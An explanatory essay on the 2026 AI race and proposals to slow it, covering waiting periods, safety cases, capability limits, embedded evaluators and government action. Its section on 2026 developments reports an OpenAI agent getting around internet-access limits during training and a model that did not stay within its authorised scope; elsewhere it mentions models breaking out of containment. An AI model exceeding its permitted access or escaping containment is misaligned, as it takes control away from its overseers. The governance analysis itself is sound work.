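| Level 2 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Level 3 | 24 | 36 | 12 | 18 |
| Level 4 | 36 | 84 | 18 | 42 |
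| Level 5 | 48 | 180 | 24 | 90 |

After 24 months, researchers in the race know more than they would at the slower pace, with 90 units against 36. But by then they are dealing with a level 5 model, and at the slower pace they would have had 180 units before meeting one. The race leaves them with half as much at every level. If the danger comes from the model's strength rather than the date, what matters is how much researchers know at each level.

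The argument assumes that researchers do as much safety work per month in a race as they would at a slower pace. If a race attracted enough money to more than double the monthly amount, the conclusion would reverse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a race to reduce safety work instead, since competitors will want most of their people and AI systems working on capability. Anthropic's experience in late 2026 gives their view some support. When it delayed its next model, it moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and began moving more than a hundred others.

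A race also makes safety tests less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its strongest system stays within the range the developer knows how to handle. Tests can show that a system is about to leave that range, but this helps only if the developer can then stop. Much of safety research consists of such tests, and they are of little use to a developer that can't stop because of competition.

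They add that a perfectly aligned AI wouldn't remove every danger. Whoever controls it could use it to seize power, and a country that expected to lose the race might start a war to avoid losing. Treaties and laws against these dangers take time, and training a better model wouldn't speed them up much.

### The case for staying ahead

People who want a careful developer to lead often begin their argument with what would happen if a reckless or hostile one led. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

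Amodei also thinks that when a careful company succeeds, it improves its competitors, which he calls a race to the top. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Once a few people have done this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks a company has the most influence on others when it is ahead, because "you can pull others upward with more force". He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

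Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is then running two races and drawing others into both. He considers Anthropic's own safety practices far from adequate, so he doesn't think getting others to match them is worth the extra speed. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company that is behind can also drive the race to the top, though less powerfully. This weakens his case for leading, since a company in second place would speed up the field less and could still set an example.

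A developer that is ahead can make its AI safer if it is willing to give up some of its lead. A company that is a year ahead can stop for six months to study its model and still be in front. But Amodei says that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of news coverage. A company with such a small lead has little time to stop for safety work, and to gain more time it would first have to go faster.

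### Four ways to enforce an order

If no developer can safely wait alone, something has to make the others wait too. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a Statement on Superintelligence that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met. In July 2026 employees of AI companies asked for something milder in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei (2026) used the same phrase that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wants progress to be slow enough for safety work to keep up, without a halt to training.

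In the same month, OpenAI proposed safety cases before large training runs. In *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, the research group Forethought proposes restricting only some abilities. The table uses Amodei's fuller November plan for the slower pace and a version by the AI Futures Project for safety cases.

| Proposal | What someone must show | Who judges | What happens otherwise |
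|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely, and the public strongly supports it | No named body | The ban continues |
| Slower pace | The model meets safety standards that rise with its ability, and people have had time to study it | Evaluators inside the company, approved auditors and a government agency | The authorities can stop training, internal use or release |
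| Safety case before training | The risk is below a limit set by the government | Outside assessors | The company can't go ahead |
| Limits on dangerous abilities only | A very large model won't do much to automate AI research or help make catastrophic weapons | An international project, through audits and its own supervisors | The company may lose the right to train models, and people may go to jail |

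The ban is the simplest and comes closest to the rule that nobody should build a system without permission. Its weakness is that nobody is assigned to decide whether a consensus exists. Researchers disagree deeply about AI, so a few of them could keep the ban in place for decades, or a government in a hurry could declare a consensus.

Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every country joined it. That is a good question because such an agreement could remove only the first reason.

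### Waiting periods and safety cases

The most specific part of Amodei's plan is a waiting period. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that, after a large advance, a company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to make the next one more capable, and that an agency could extend the wait. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people.

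He compares the waiting period to a control rod. The delayed neutrons in Fermi's pile might be a closer comparison, because they lengthen each generation, as a wait does. If each model would otherwise take four months to help produce the next, a 90-day wait makes the generation 75% longer. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which would add about 12%. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, notes that Anthropic may lengthen the wait and mentions METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

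A waiting period gives people time to learn but doesn't require them to, whereas a safety case requires results. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe safety cases as defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, an idea that comes from industries where accidents can kill. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) propose that developers also explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes designing and training it. The difference matters because a rule that covered only released products would not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers models it has released and, in some cases, internal use where a model might get around oversight.

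Developers can't examine a model before they train it, so they may find it hard to argue that its aims will be good. They could rely on containment instead, as biologists did in the 1970s, and argue that it would hold even if the model's aims were bad. That argument gets weaker as models get better at breaking out.

### Should some abilities stay free of limits?

Forethought thinks a rule against all advanced AI would block useful systems along with dangerous ones. Forethought would instead restrict large training runs aimed at automating AI research or chip design, because it expects such automation to set off progress too fast for people to manage. Companies could still build AI for cancer screening, for example. Governments would offer grants, prizes and purchase commitments for AI that helps people forecast events, analyse policies or negotiate treaties.

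This applies differential technological development to the abilities of AI. Companies could still make large profits without the forbidden ability, so they would have less to gain by cheating. Countries outside the project would share in the benefits and have less reason to start a rival one.

It is hard to decide which models Forethought's rule should restrict. One reader asked how anyone would define AI that can meaningfully do AI research, and Forethought worries that outsiders could add forbidden abilities to a permitted model. By late 2026 the problem was worse, because Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its systems. Writing software is one of the main things customers pay for, and the same skill speeds up AI research. A government that adopted the rule now would have to restrict a product that companies already sell.

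### Who should judge?

All these schemes need a judge whom the developers don't control. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he called for a slowdown. Amodei agrees that self-regulation isn't enough and wants a law. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, worries instead that officials with the power to stop AI would be hard to control, and that large companies would shape the rules to keep smaller ones out.

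A developer will wait only if it can check that its rivals are waiting. Embedded evaluators are meant to help with this by seeing what employees see. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Mowshowitz writes that the companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that written risk assessments will restrain a company that wants to game them. Both are serious problems for any agreement to wait.

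### What developers did in 2026

Several companies once promised to stop if they couldn't make their systems safe. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three early policies and found that each set conditions for halting both development and release. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge, as the payoff table would lead one to expect. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

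But the companies did stop some work that summer. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training, and the company paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

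These decisions show that companies can stop when it is in their own interest. An AI company whose agents attack other businesses may face lawsuits and lose customers, so it gains from fixing the problem even if its rivals carry on. Waiting because of a danger that everyone shares is harder, and these decisions don't show whether companies would do it.

Anthropic came closer to this in November, when it postponed pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, until January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the six-week delay, that the company was using it to improve security and alignment, and that it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. He called the six weeks "very substantial". In Gan's model the sacrifice is small, because falling six weeks behind two rivals it had been level with lowers a company's chance of winning the prize from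 33% to about 31%.

The delay was also only partial. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller research projects. It paused the general release of new frontier models, but it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier that month, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Google had meanwhile released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, if Freedom Bunker is right. A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

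A company can hold back a release without slowing its research. Musk said in September that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new abilities from the public. That would protect people from misuse by customers, but a company could still use the unreleased model to build a stronger one. We can therefore infer little about OpenAI's pace from the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. A waiting period on internal use would slow development more than holding back a release.

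### Can governments make everyone wait?

Companies can't easily agree among themselves to limit the pace of AI development, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Amodei says that some forms of coordination will need government support. But the United States government has declined to slow AI down. The newsletter writer Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's proposal in September and said that "whoever wins AI wins".

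Later that month Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. If such audits led every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, Gan's model predicts that the companies would race harder and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%. With the same spending and a common rule on speed, it would be 4.1%.

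An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Romero quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep American control of the most advanced technology. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. If a waiting period delayed each generation of American models by 90 days and Chinese developers faced no delay, a six-month lead would be gone after two generations. With a 60-day wait, a twelve-month lead would be gone after six generations.

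That may be too pessimistic, because developers who are behind catch up partly by copying the leader, and a slower leader gives them less to copy. Amodei would also tighten export controls on chips, and he welcomes the hotline for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to in September. Even so, a waiting period that only one country observes probably can't last for many generations.

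A law has become somewhat more likely since then. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, and Amodei has offered his five principles as a basis for legislation. A bill would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.
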